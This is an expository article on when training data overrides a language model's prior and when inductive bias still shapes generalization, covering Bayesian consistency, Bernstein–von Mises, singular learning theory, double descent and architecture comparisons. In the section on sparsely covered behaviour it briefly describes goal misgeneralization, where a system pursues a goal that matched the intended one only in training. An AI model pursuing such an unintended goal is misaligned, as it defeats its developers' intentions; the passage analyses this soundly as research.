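# When training data overrides a language model's prior, and when inductive bias still decides how it generalizes

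## Priors, inductive biases and the claim that data overrides them

Machine learning systems generalize from a finite set of training examples to inputs outside that set. The examples alone cannot determine the outputs for those inputs, because many rules fit the examples but disagree elsewhere. Inductive bias is whatever, apart from the training data, makes a learner settle on one rule over another. In a neural network, it comes from the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters), the random starting values of the parameters, and any earlier training. Its close counterpart in Bayesian statistics is the prior, and several theorems show that the prior's influence fades as data accumulates. Large language models learn from trillions of words, so their inductive biases may seem hardly to matter any more.

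### Updating by odds

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each one a weight before seeing any data. That weight is the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the data that then arrives. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the weights sum to one, gives the posterior. When only two hypotheses A and B are in question the rescaling cancels, and what remains is a rule about odds:

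P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a learner is comparing two hypotheses about a coin. Hypothesis A is that it lands heads three times in four, B is that it is fair, and the learner starts with odds of 1000 to 1 against A. Each head multiplies the odds for A by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5. If A is true, the odds grow by about 0.19 doublings per flip on average, so they are roughly even after about 53 flips. Starting from a million to one against A would double the number of flips needed, because the prior odds are multiplied in once while each flip adds another factor.

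The formula implies two limits on how data can change the odds. A hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the data. And if A and B assign the same probability to an observation, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

### How language models train

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Summed instead of averaged, this loss is the negative log-likelihood of the whole text. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses the same identity for classifiers. The difference between two models' average losses, multiplied by the number of tokens, is therefore the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. If one model's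 loss is lower by 0.1 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit, about 1.44 bits), the likelihood ratio in its favor over a million tokens is e to the power 100,000.

The loss has a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Expected cross-entropy splits into the entropy of the source, which no model can remove, and the KL divergence between source and model:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

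Here p is the distribution that generates the data and q is the model's. The divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with q instead of p, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The 0.19 doublings per coin flip were a KL divergence in bits. The average weights each x by p(x), so the model's predictions where p(x) is zero add nothing to the sum, whatever they are.

Developers first pretrain a model on a large, mixed body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, chosen data, or with rewards, to get the behavior they want. Pretraining is often close to single-epoch, meaning that the model trains on each example about once. The loss on each new batch then measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on, unless the batch repeats older material.

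### In what sense a network has a prior

The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes inductive biases, from the Bayesian perspective, as assumptions about the desired function made before any observation. In a neural network, these assumptions are implicit rather than written out as a list of weighted hypotheses. Each random draw of all the parameters, as at initialization, gives a network that computes some function f, and over many draws some functions appear far more often than others. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the prior P(f) as the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute f.

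The distribution is very uneven. Under fairly general conditions, P(f) is at most roughly 2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor, where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Complex functions can therefore have only tiny shares. This limit alone does not guarantee a bias toward simple functions, and Mingard and colleagues cite networks with certain activation functions and large initial weights in which the bias weakens. But experiments mostly find the bias in the networks people normally train.

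A learner needs some inductive bias to generalize. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label 100 new images as one of two classes, and a learner that gave them all equal weight, whatever the training labels, could only guess. The essay *Inductive Bias* makes the same point with balls drawn from an urn. Under a maximum-entropy prior, each ball gives no information about the next, so no amount of evidence improves the learner's predictions. A bias speeds up learning if it fits the world, but otherwise slows it down or leads to wrong conclusions.

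Inductive biases also differ in whether data can override them. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Wilson calls this a restriction bias and contrasts it with a soft bias, which leaves every solution available but favors some, so data can override it. His example of a soft bias is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits a straight line when the points lie on one, but uses its higher-order terms when the data are more complicated. Wilson also cites a finding that vision transformers, which lack the hard constraint, can be more consistent across image positions after training than convolutional networks.

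### Does training work like Bayesian updating?

A language model can have a prior without updating it by Bayes' rule. Language models train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which repeatedly computes the loss on a small batch of examples and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This procedure doesn't explicitly compute a posterior.

Mingard and colleagues compared the functions found by training with those drawn from a Bayesian posterior. The task was to classify MNIST handwritten digits as even or odd, with 10,000 images for training and 100 for testing, and they defined a "function" as the labels a network gave to the 100 test images. They trained a network with two hidden layers a million times from new random parameters, stopping each run once it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared. Ideally, they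 would have sampled the posterior by drawing random networks and keeping those that fit the training data, but this is infeasible with 10,000 images. They instead drew a million samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide.

The two counts agreed closely. For the functions both methods found often, the probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Correlations were similar, though sometimes weaker, for other optimizers, for convolutional networks on images of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews. The agreement improved as the training set grew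 from 1,000 to 20,000 images. It worsened sharply when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found then carried 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. The researchers concluded that the architecture supplies most of the inductive bias and SGD adds second-order corrections.

Later tests have complicated this picture. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by sampling finite networks at random and keeping those with no training errors. The computation required rises exponentially with the number of images, so the training sets had to be tiny. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, the random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images, and properly initialized SGD averaged 96.3%. An earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues had found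 the two roughly equal. Peleg and Hein attributed that result to a poor initialization that had held SGD back.

In *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular simulation to compare typical low-loss networks with the networks SGD reached. They found that the typical networks generally did better on test data, and that the advantage was clearest in narrow networks.

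Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many of the networks that fit the training set reach each level of test accuracy. With their basic network on MNIST, SGD's lead in test accuracy over the typical fitting network fell from 27.4 percentage points at 30 training images to 11.7 at 300 and 6.7 at 600. The lead shrank between 30 and 300 images in all six combinations of two datasets and three architectures, but it widened slightly in three of them between 300 and 600, so the trend is weak evidence about what happens at large scale.

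Theory gives reasons to expect some remaining difference between training with SGD and sampling from the Bayesian posterior. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a network. They proved that when width is large relative to depth, solutions that generalize well do not dominate the set of solutions that fit the data, and gradient descent is needed to find them. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) analyzes a solvable model in which SGD ends up confined to a set of parameters with zero Bayesian probability, so the KL divergence between the SGD and Bayesian distributions is infinite. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) reports a milder mismatch in small networks on a toy dataset. SGD visited one cluster of solutions too often, and its distribution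 matched an approximate posterior only after tempering, a reweighting that flattens or sharpens a distribution. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think real training probably does not sample from the posterior, but they find it reasonable that training lands in separate low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their prior volume.

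These results do not settle the question for language models. The networks in these experiments had far more parameters than training examples, and the main comparisons trained them until no errors remained, usually over many passes through the data. A language model in single-epoch pretraining sees each passage about once, and its loss never reaches zero. Mingard and colleagues also assumed noise-free labels, so a function's likelihood is 1 if it fits every training image and 0 if it does not. More images eliminate functions but do not change the relative odds of those that remain, which are still set by the prior. The experiment therefore identifies the source of inductive bias, but it cannot show data weakening that bias among functions that all fit, because the noise-free assumption rules this out.

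The closest test on language models themselves is a small one by Ujváry et al. (2025), *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*. They trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and gave them prompts unlike the training data. The models could combine familiar elements correctly even where the Bayesian posterior was undefined, which happens when every hypothesis gives the prompt zero probability. So it is probably best to treat a language model's "prior" as an approximation that is decent near the training data but becomes doubtful far from it.

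### The claim in its strong and restricted forms

The strong form of the claim is that inductive bias becomes negligible with enough data. In *Inductive biases stick around*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger says he has sometimes heard people infer this from the Bayesian result about priors, and he rejects the inference.

The claim that data overrides the prior is understandable given the scale of pretraining. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that randomly drawn parameters would reproduce Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, to within 0.01 nats with a probability of one in 10 to the power 360 million. Their method tends to underestimate this probability, so the true figure may be less extreme. The negative logarithm of their estimate is about 830 million nats. If a Bayesian learner gave Pythia 31M this prior probability and nearly all the remaining weight to a rival model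 that predicted worse by 0.1 nats per token, it would recover after about 8.3 billion tokens, whereas current pretraining runs use trillions.

A bound that Wilson presents makes a related point without assuming that the learner is Bayesian. For n independent examples and a loss confined to a range of width Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √( [log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ] / 2n )

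where P(h) is the prior weight of the hypothesis h that training arrived at. A low prior weight loosens the guarantee, and four times as much data halves the effect. But "expected loss" here means loss on new examples from the same source as the old ones. For inputs from any other source the bound gives no guarantee.

The restricted claim is therefore that inductive bias stops mattering for behavior that the training data covers well. On this view, bias still matters only for behavior that the data covers rarely and for off-distribution inputs, which the process behind the data would never or almost never produce. This version is much easier to defend, but it is wrong if bias also shapes behavior on well-covered inputs, as Hubinger argues. It may also be weaker than it sounds, because the exceptions could include much of the behavior people care about.

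A training example can change the odds between two hypotheses only if they predict different things for it, so the size of the dataset does not determine which of the following three situations applies. Such examples have to be counted separately for each question about a model's behavior, and the same model can be in all three situations at once.

When the training data covers a pattern well, as it does verb agreement in ordinary English sentences, an enormous number of examples distinguish the right rule from the alternatives. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem addresses this kind of case, giving conditions under which the posterior stops depending on the prior.

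If the training data doesn't cover any case where two hypotheses make different predictions, every likelihood ratio between them is 1. Even a trillion tokens leave their odds unchanged, so inductive bias alone decides between them. Goal misgeneralization is an example when nothing in training distinguished the intended goal from the one the system learned. The system then competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

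Rarely covered facts fall in between. A fact about a small town may appear in three documents out of billions, so only three examples provide evidence for it, however large the rest of the corpus is. In the coin example, three heads in a row reduce the odds against the biased coin from 1000:1 to about 296:1.

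## How accumulating data overwhelms a prior, and the conditions this needs

Two learners with different priors usually come to agree if they see enough of the same data. This fading of the prior's influence, called prior washout, is easiest to follow with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Each learner now spreads its weight over every possible probability of heads from 0 to 1, instead of comparing two hypotheses about the coin.

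The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for this problem. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and acts like a record of a earlier heads and b earlier tails. An open-minded learner starts from Beta(1,1), which gives every probability equal weight. A stubborn learner starts from Beta(20,80), which has a mean of 0.2 and puts nearly all its weight between 0.1 and 0.3. After n flips with h heads, the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + n − h), and its mean is (a + h)/(a + b + n). If exactly 70% of the flips are heads, the posterior means are:

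| Flips | Starting from Beta(1,1) | Starting from Beta(20,80) | Share of real flips in the stubborn learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.245 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.696 | 0.450 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.655 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 99% |

The stubborn learner's 100 imaginary flips never go away, but they become an ever smaller share of the total.

By a stricter measure, total variation distance, the prior still matters after 10,000 flips. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two learners can assign to the true figure lying in the same range. Each posterior then has a standard deviation of about 0.0046, and their means are roughly one standard deviation apart, which gives a distance of about 41 percentage points. It falls to about 4 points after a million flips, because the gap between the means shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard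 deviations only in proportion to 1/√n.

### When the posterior finds the truth

A posterior is consistent if the probability it gives to every neighborhood of the truth tends to 1 as data accumulates. Two learners with consistent posteriors therefore agree in the limit.

According to *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification*, the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that if any method can learn the truth from the data, then a Bayesian learner can too, for every truth in some set that has prior probability 1. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) proves a version that also covers the speed of convergence. However, the exceptions have probability zero only under the learner's own prior. The theorem still holds for a learner whose prior gives no weight to coins that favor heads, even if that learner is wrong about every such coin.

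The statistician David Freedman showed that, for data with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior is consistent exactly when the truth lies in the support of the prior, meaning that the prior gives some weight to every neighborhood of the truth. Both Beta priors meet this condition, but a prior spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 doesn't if the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Its posterior concentrates at 0.5 however many times the coin is flipped.

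With infinitely many possible outcomes, support in this sense is not enough. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) explains a 1965 counterexample by Freedman. The data are positive integers, and the true distribution gives every integer some probability. The learner puts half the prior weight on a single wrong distribution, Q, which also gives every integer some probability. The other half goes to distributions that each exclude at least one integer. Some of these are arbitrarily close to the truth because they exclude only very rare integers. But once an excluded integer appears in the data, that distribution's likelihood drops to zero and stays there. For suitable choices of the prior, the data eventually eliminate all these nearly correct distributions, and the learner becomes increasingly certain of Q, even though it is wrong.

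Statisticians disagree about how worrying this is. Freedman proved that, in this setting, the combinations of truth and prior that lead to acceptable behavior form a "meagre" set, which is small topologically but not necessarily in probability. *Consistency of Bayes estimators of a binary regression function* calls his example "neither pathological nor rare", and *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) argues that people wrongly assume such failures need contrived priors. But the priors statisticians normally use for this kind of data do behave well.

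Lorraine Schwartz's condition excludes Freedman's example by requiring the prior to give positive weight to the hypotheses within every positive KL divergence of the truth, however small. In Freedman's construction, every distribution that rules out a possible integer has an infinite KL divergence from the truth, so the condition fails even though some of those distributions look nearly right. Schwartz's condition guarantees consistency in a weak sense. For a stricter sense, based on the Hellinger distance, *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) reports only one known counterexample that meets Schwartz's condition, and finds that it depends on an unnatural link between the prior, the model and the truth.

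Language models avoid the specific failure Freedman described, because their output layer gives every token a probability above zero. If texts have a maximum length, the number of possible texts is also finite. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens, so a guarantee about the limit of infinite data is little help in predicting what happens after a few trillion tokens.

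### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Consistency concerns where the posterior ends up, while the Bernstein–von Mises theorem also gives its shape. For a model with parameters θ, a true value θ* and n samples,

posterior of θ ≈ Normal( θ̂, I(θ*)⁻¹ / n )

θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. I(θ*) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's predicted distribution changes as the parameters move away from θ*. The total variation distance between the two sides tends to zero, and the prior does not appear on the right-hand side. For the coin, both learners' posteriors approach a normal distribution centered on the observed frequency of heads, with variance 0.21/n.

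The classical theorem assumes that:

- the samples are independent and come from the same distribution;
- the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution;
- the predicted distribution changes smoothly with the parameters;
- the Fisher information matrix is nonsingular, so that every small change in the parameters changes the predictions;
- the prior density is continuous and positive at the truth.

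It also requires that statistical tests can separate the true parameter value from distant ones, and that the number of parameters stays fixed as the sample size n grows.

The consequences depend on which assumption fails. Suppose someone records each flip 100 times, and the learner treats the copies as independent. After 10,000 entries the learner has seen only 100 real flips, so its posterior is ten times too narrow and the prior has lost its influence sooner than the evidence justifies.

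Without smoothness, the posterior may never become normal. If the data are numbers drawn uniformly between zero and an unknown maximum, the posterior for that maximum is zero below the largest number seen so far, jumps up at that number, and declines above it. An ordinary prior still loses its influence as data accumulate, so the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary for that to happen.

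When a model is misspecified, no parameter value gives the true distribution of the data. *Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (Spokoiny, 2018) shows that the target is then the parameter value with the highest expected log-likelihood, which is also the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. The posterior still concentrates around this value, but its width is generally wrong, so 95% credible intervals may not contain this value in 95% of datasets.

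A misspecified model can keep predicting poorly however much data it gets. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a learner who assumes independent flips becomes certain that the probability of heads is 0.5 and has a log loss of 0.69 nats on every flip. A learner who lets each flip depend on the one before soon predicts almost perfectly. The data have overridden the first learner's prior over probabilities, but no number of flips can remove the assumption of independence, which is a restriction bias in Wilson's term from the previous section.

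Singular Fisher information matters most for neural networks. As a simple example, a coin's probability of heads could be the product of two parameters, a and b, each between 0 and 1. The flips show that ab is close to 0.7, but they can't distinguish a = 0.7 and b = 1 from a = 0.8 and b = 0.875. However many flips are observed, the posterior's spread along the curve ab = 0.7 still depends on the prior. This non-identifiability is harmless because every point on the curve gives the same predictions for all flips. A later section covers cases where the predictions differ on inputs absent from the training data.

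Ordinary networks have the same property. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's function. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, uses this example in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, to explain why asymptotic normality breaks down for neural networks, a problem that more data would not fix.

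*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) gives a small linear example in which the network multiplies the input by a sum of M products, each of two weights. The data fix that sum, but as M grows, the posterior variance of each weight approaches its prior variance. The data can therefore determine the function completely and still provide almost no information about any single weight.

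### Too many parameters for the theorem

Even with nonsingular Fisher information, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem can fail if there are too many parameters for the amount of data. Spokoiny found that, for n independent samples and smooth models with d parameters, the maximum-likelihood estimate is consistent when d/n is small, but his version of the theorem needs d³/n to be small.

*Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2024) covers generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, and models that estimate the probabilities of d + 1 outcomes from counts. It shows that the posterior's total variation distance from the normal distribution is at most about c√(d²/n), so n needs to be much larger than d², rather than d³, if the factor c stays bounded. Katsevich proves that c stays bounded for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs.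 For counts of outcomes, c is at least √d, so the guarantee still needs n to be much larger than d³.

Panov and Spokoiny (2014), in *Finite Sample Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems*, constructed a model in which the theorem fails near this limit. They divided n random counts into d equal groups, gave each group its own unknown rate, and estimated the average logarithm of the rates. When d³/n is close to zero, the posterior centers on the maximum-likelihood estimate. When d³ equals n, the posterior's center is half a posterior standard deviation away from that estimate, and for larger d the offset can grow to any number of standard deviations.

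This happens because the posterior for each group's log rate is centered slightly above the maximum-likelihood estimate. Averaging over many groups narrows the posterior but does not remove this shared offset. Panov and Spokoiny used an exponential prior on each rate, and a prior flat in the log rate would reverse the offset's sign.

If every token counts as an independent sample, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a d²/n of about 3.5 billion and a d³/n of about 2.5 × 10²⁰. Katsevich's bound requires d²/n to be close to zero. Counting tokens also overstates the number of independent samples, since tokens in the same document depend heavily on one another. If each document of 1,000 tokens counted as one sample, the model would have 50 parameters per sample.

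These large ratios are best read as showing that existing proofs don't support the claim that data overwhelms the prior on a language model's parameters. They don't prove that the prior still matters, because Katsevich's condition is sufficient rather than necessary and concerns models much simpler than transformers. For linear regression with normally distributed noise, Katsevich cites a result that needs only d/n to be small, and here d/n is 70 billion divided by 1.4 trillion, or 0.05. The singular Fisher information is a stronger reason to think the theorem doesn't apply.

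### Predictions can converge when parameters do not

People use a language model for its predictions, so whether those converge is a better test than whether its individual weights do. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. For the coin with two parameters, this average is the posterior mean of ab, which tends to 0.7 although a and b stay uncertain. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* gives the general result that if the posterior over distributions is consistent, the averaged prediction converges to the true distribution. The hypotheses here are distributions, so it doesn't matter how many parameter settings produce each one.

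A simple inequality also limits how much a bad prior can cost in prediction. The probability that the Bayesian average gives to all the data is at least P(h) × P(data | h), for any hypothesis h. Taking negative logarithms,

total loss of the Bayesian average ≤ total loss of h + log [1 / P(h)]

This does not require independence, smoothness or identifiable parameters. The prior's penalty is a fixed total, so its average per token shrinks as the number of tokens grows. The previous section put the penalty for finding a network close to Pythia 31M at about 830 million nats. Spread over 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 0.0006 nats per token.

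So although the Bernstein–von Mises theorem fails for a network's parameters, data can still remove almost all of the prior's effect on its average loss. But an average over typical text doesn't guarantee anything about off-distribution inputs, and a rare enough pattern hardly affects it.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the Bayesian posterior when the Fisher information is singular. Its central quantity is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data after averaging over its prior:

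F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Here w stands for the parameters, φ(w) for their prior density, and Lₙ(w) for the average loss on n samples. If the integral covers only one region of parameter space, a lower free energy means more posterior weight for that region. Watanabe's approximation for large n, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives it, is

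F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded

L is the loss at the region's best parameters, and λ is the region's learning coefficient. The multiplicity m affects only the much smaller log log n term.

The λ log n term comes from the volume of parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's best. After n samples, parameters whose loss is much more than 1/n above the best have lost nearly all their weight. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with a single parameter w whose excess loss is w². The values of w with excess loss below 1/n form an interval of length 2/√n. The negative logarithm of this length is ½ log n plus a constant, so λ is 1/2.

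With d such parameters, λ is d/2, as in the penalty from classical statistics. Flat directions in the loss reduce λ. The two-parameter coin depends on both a and b, but its loss rises only when their product moves away from 0.7, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. In the interview with Filan, Murfet describes a ten-variable loss that behaves like a sum of only eight squares, so λ is 4 instead of 5.

If the prior density is positive around the best parameters, it changes only the bounded terms, so its influence becomes negligible relative to log n as n grows. The learning coefficient λ still matters because it depends on how the architecture turns parameters into functions. It therefore measures part of the bias toward certain functions that the previous section described in randomly drawn networks.

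Murfet also gives a formula for the average excess loss on new data at the end of Bayesian learning, which is about λ/n. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the classical value λ = d/2 would give an excess of only 0.025 nats per token, and flat directions would make it smaller. This is a rough guide, because the formula assumes independent samples and a very large n.

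### More data can strengthen a bias

When the best parameters in two regions make identical predictions on the training distribution, the nL terms cancel, and the odds in favor of the region with the lower learning coefficient grow roughly as n to the power Δλ, where Δλ is the difference between the two coefficients. If Δλ is 10, this factor is 10³⁰ after a thousand samples and 10⁶⁰ after a million. More data strengthens the preference, which is the opposite of prior washout. *Patterning* (2026) states that λ determines which algorithm the posterior favors among solutions with equal loss.

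This is consistent with the rule that data cannot change the odds between hypotheses that predict the same thing. The rule holds for two exact parameter settings with identical predictions, but each region also contains slightly worse settings, which the data gradually rule out. A region with a lower λ keeps more of its volume as data accumulate, so its share of the posterior rises.

The two regions have to make the same predictions on the training distribution. If their predictions differ but their expected losses are equal, random variation in the sample makes the gap between their total losses grow like √n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n.

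When the best losses differ, the term nΔL grows much faster than Δλ log n. A region with lower loss and a higher learning coefficient takes over once

nΔL > Δλ log n

If Δλ is 1,000 and the loss gap is 0.001 nats per sample, the more accurate region takes over after about 17 million samples. With the same Δλ and 10¹² samples, it takes over if the gap is more than about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ nats per sample. Almost any difference on common text would be larger than this, but a rare pattern can produce a smaller gap, as a later section shows.

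Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observed such a switch in small transformers in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of inputs and noisy outputs related by a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The researchers drew the rules from a fixed set and varied its size from one rule to 32,768. In one further run, they used unlimited new rules.

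Two strategies can solve this task. Ridge regression estimates the rule from the pairs seen so far and works for any rule. A model can also memorize the fixed set of rules and infer which one is in use, which gives a lower training loss than ridge regression but poor predictions for new rules. Both strategies are Bayesian estimates with different priors over the rules, so they disagree most early in a sequence, when the model has seen few pairs.

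For sets of intermediate size, the transformers first came close to ridge regression and then moved toward the memorized rules. Their loss on new rules fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this by a changing balance in the free energy, in which the simpler strategy does better early on and accuracy counts for more later. They report that estimates of the learning coefficient support this explanation. Overriding the preference for simplicity improved the training loss here but made the model worse at generalizing to new rules.

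### Does the Bayesian limit apply to SGD?

The formula compares posteriors as the number of samples grows, while SGD moves a single set of parameters step by step. A posterior can shift its weight to a distant region as soon as the free energy there is lower, but SGD has to find a path there and may stay where it is. Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification so far, and he doubts that anyone will settle the relationship soon. Levine calls it a "central open question" whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The comparisons of SGD with Bayesian sampling in the previous section did not settle the matter either.

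Experiments give the theory some support. Murfet's group trained language models of about three million parameters and found four or five stages of development, most of them hard to see in the loss curve. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its link to SGD remains a conjecture.

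*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested more directly whether changes in free energy predict how long a network takes to switch from one solution to another. It had less success, finding mixed evidence both in modular addition and in a small network that stores more features than it has dimensions.

λ is also hard to measure. Researchers estimate it by using noisy gradient steps to sample parameters near the trained ones. Murfet said these estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known. Language models have no known value to check against, and he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute size.

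The terms that the approximation omits may also be large. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that lower-order terms may play a significant role, and describes the learning coefficient as a starting point rather than a complete account. Terms that stay bounded as n grows can still increase with the number of parameters. Suppose that, in a model with 70 billion parameters, the bounded terms of two regions differ by one nat per 100 parameters. The total difference is then 700 million nats, about 25,000 times the 27,600 nats that Δλ log n contributed in the example with 10¹² samples. With that many samples, the loss gap would have to be 0.0007 nats per sample to outweigh it, instead of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

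## What inductive bias still changes on the training distribution

Under the restricted claim, inductive bias can matter only where training data is rare or absent. Hubinger objects in his 2019 post *Inductive biases stick around* that inductive bias explains why large networks generalize better than small ones. He bases this on an effect called double descent.

### Double descent

When researchers train networks of increasing size on the same dataset, each until its training error stops falling, test error first falls with size. It then rises near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit every training example, and often falls again in still larger networks.

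Curve fitting shows how this can happen. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through ten noisy points in exactly one way, so it fits the noise and often swings widely between the points. A polynomial with fifty coefficients can pass through them in infinitely many ways. If the fitting procedure favors small coefficients, it may choose a much smoother curve that predicts new points better. Both curves fit the data perfectly, so the improvement comes from the procedure's bias toward small coefficients.

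Hubinger calls the two falls a "likelihood descent" and a "prior descent". Below the threshold, larger networks do better because they fit the data better. Above it, the fit is already perfect, so he credits all further gains to the prior that the architecture and SGD impose. He concludes that larger networks can find simpler solutions than smaller ones, at least among networks with no training error.

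Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under the post that more data does reduce the influence of inductive bias if the model's size stays fixed. If the dataset stays fixed and the model grows, the influence should increase, because the same data has to narrow down a larger set of candidates. Developers usually increase both, so the net change can't be predicted from either effect alone.

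Shah also expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", with too few parameters to fit all their training data. The second fall in test error would then be mostly irrelevant to them. Another commenter, samsamoa, pointed out that the rise in error disappears if training stops once error on held-out data stops falling. Hubinger found this plausible, but still thought double descent showed that bigger models have better inductive biases.

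Single-epoch pretraining fits Shah's description. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite a standard recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter and note that developers of smaller models sometimes use 2,000. To reach zero training loss, a model would have to store everything unpredictable in its training text. Kim and colleagues' fitted loss curves for web text level off at about 1.9 nats (2.7 bits) per token. If that is the unpredictable part, each parameter would have to store about 55 bits at 20 tokens per parameter, but parameters commonly have only 16 bits. When a model sees each passage only once, memorizing the noise in earlier passages also doesn't help it predict later ones.

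Double descent is therefore weak evidence about ordinary pretraining. Inductive bias could still matter in pretraining if models with the same training loss behaved differently, or if a better bias let a model reach that loss with less data.

### Llama and Mamba on the same data

The main evidence that data outweighs architecture comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 6,000 checkpoints, or copies of models saved at different points in training. The researchers' own models were mostly Llama and Mamba models, each with about 420 million parameters. Llama is a transformer, which compares each token directly with earlier tokens, while Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a summary of the earlier text and updates it with every token.

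The researchers trained both on three datasets: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (a filtered crawl of the web), and The Pile UC (a mixed collection without its copyrighted parts). They plotted each checkpoint's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. Checkpoints of the same model form a curve, with better ones further along it. If a change to the model produces checkpoints on the same curve, it hasn't altered how performance on one dataset carries over to the other.

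The curves generally followed a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets, and E_x and E_y estimate the lowest losses that models trained on the given corpus can reach on those datasets. K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture barely moved it, and changing the model size, context length, learning rate, learning-rate schedule or weight decay had almost no effect.

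Direct comparisons after about 8 billion tokens show the same pattern. The table lists losses for the 417-million-parameter Llama first and the 421-million-parameter Mamba second. ARC-Easy, one of the five averaged tasks, consists of school science questions.

| Pretraining corpus | Loss on that corpus | Average loss on five test tasks | Loss on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 / 2.90 | 4.04 / 3.88 | 5.73 / 5.27 |
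| The Pile UC | 2.75 / 2.75 | 4.68 / 4.70 | 5.96 / 6.07 |
| C4 | 3.17 / 3.17 | 4.78 / 4.75 | 6.25 / 6.34 |

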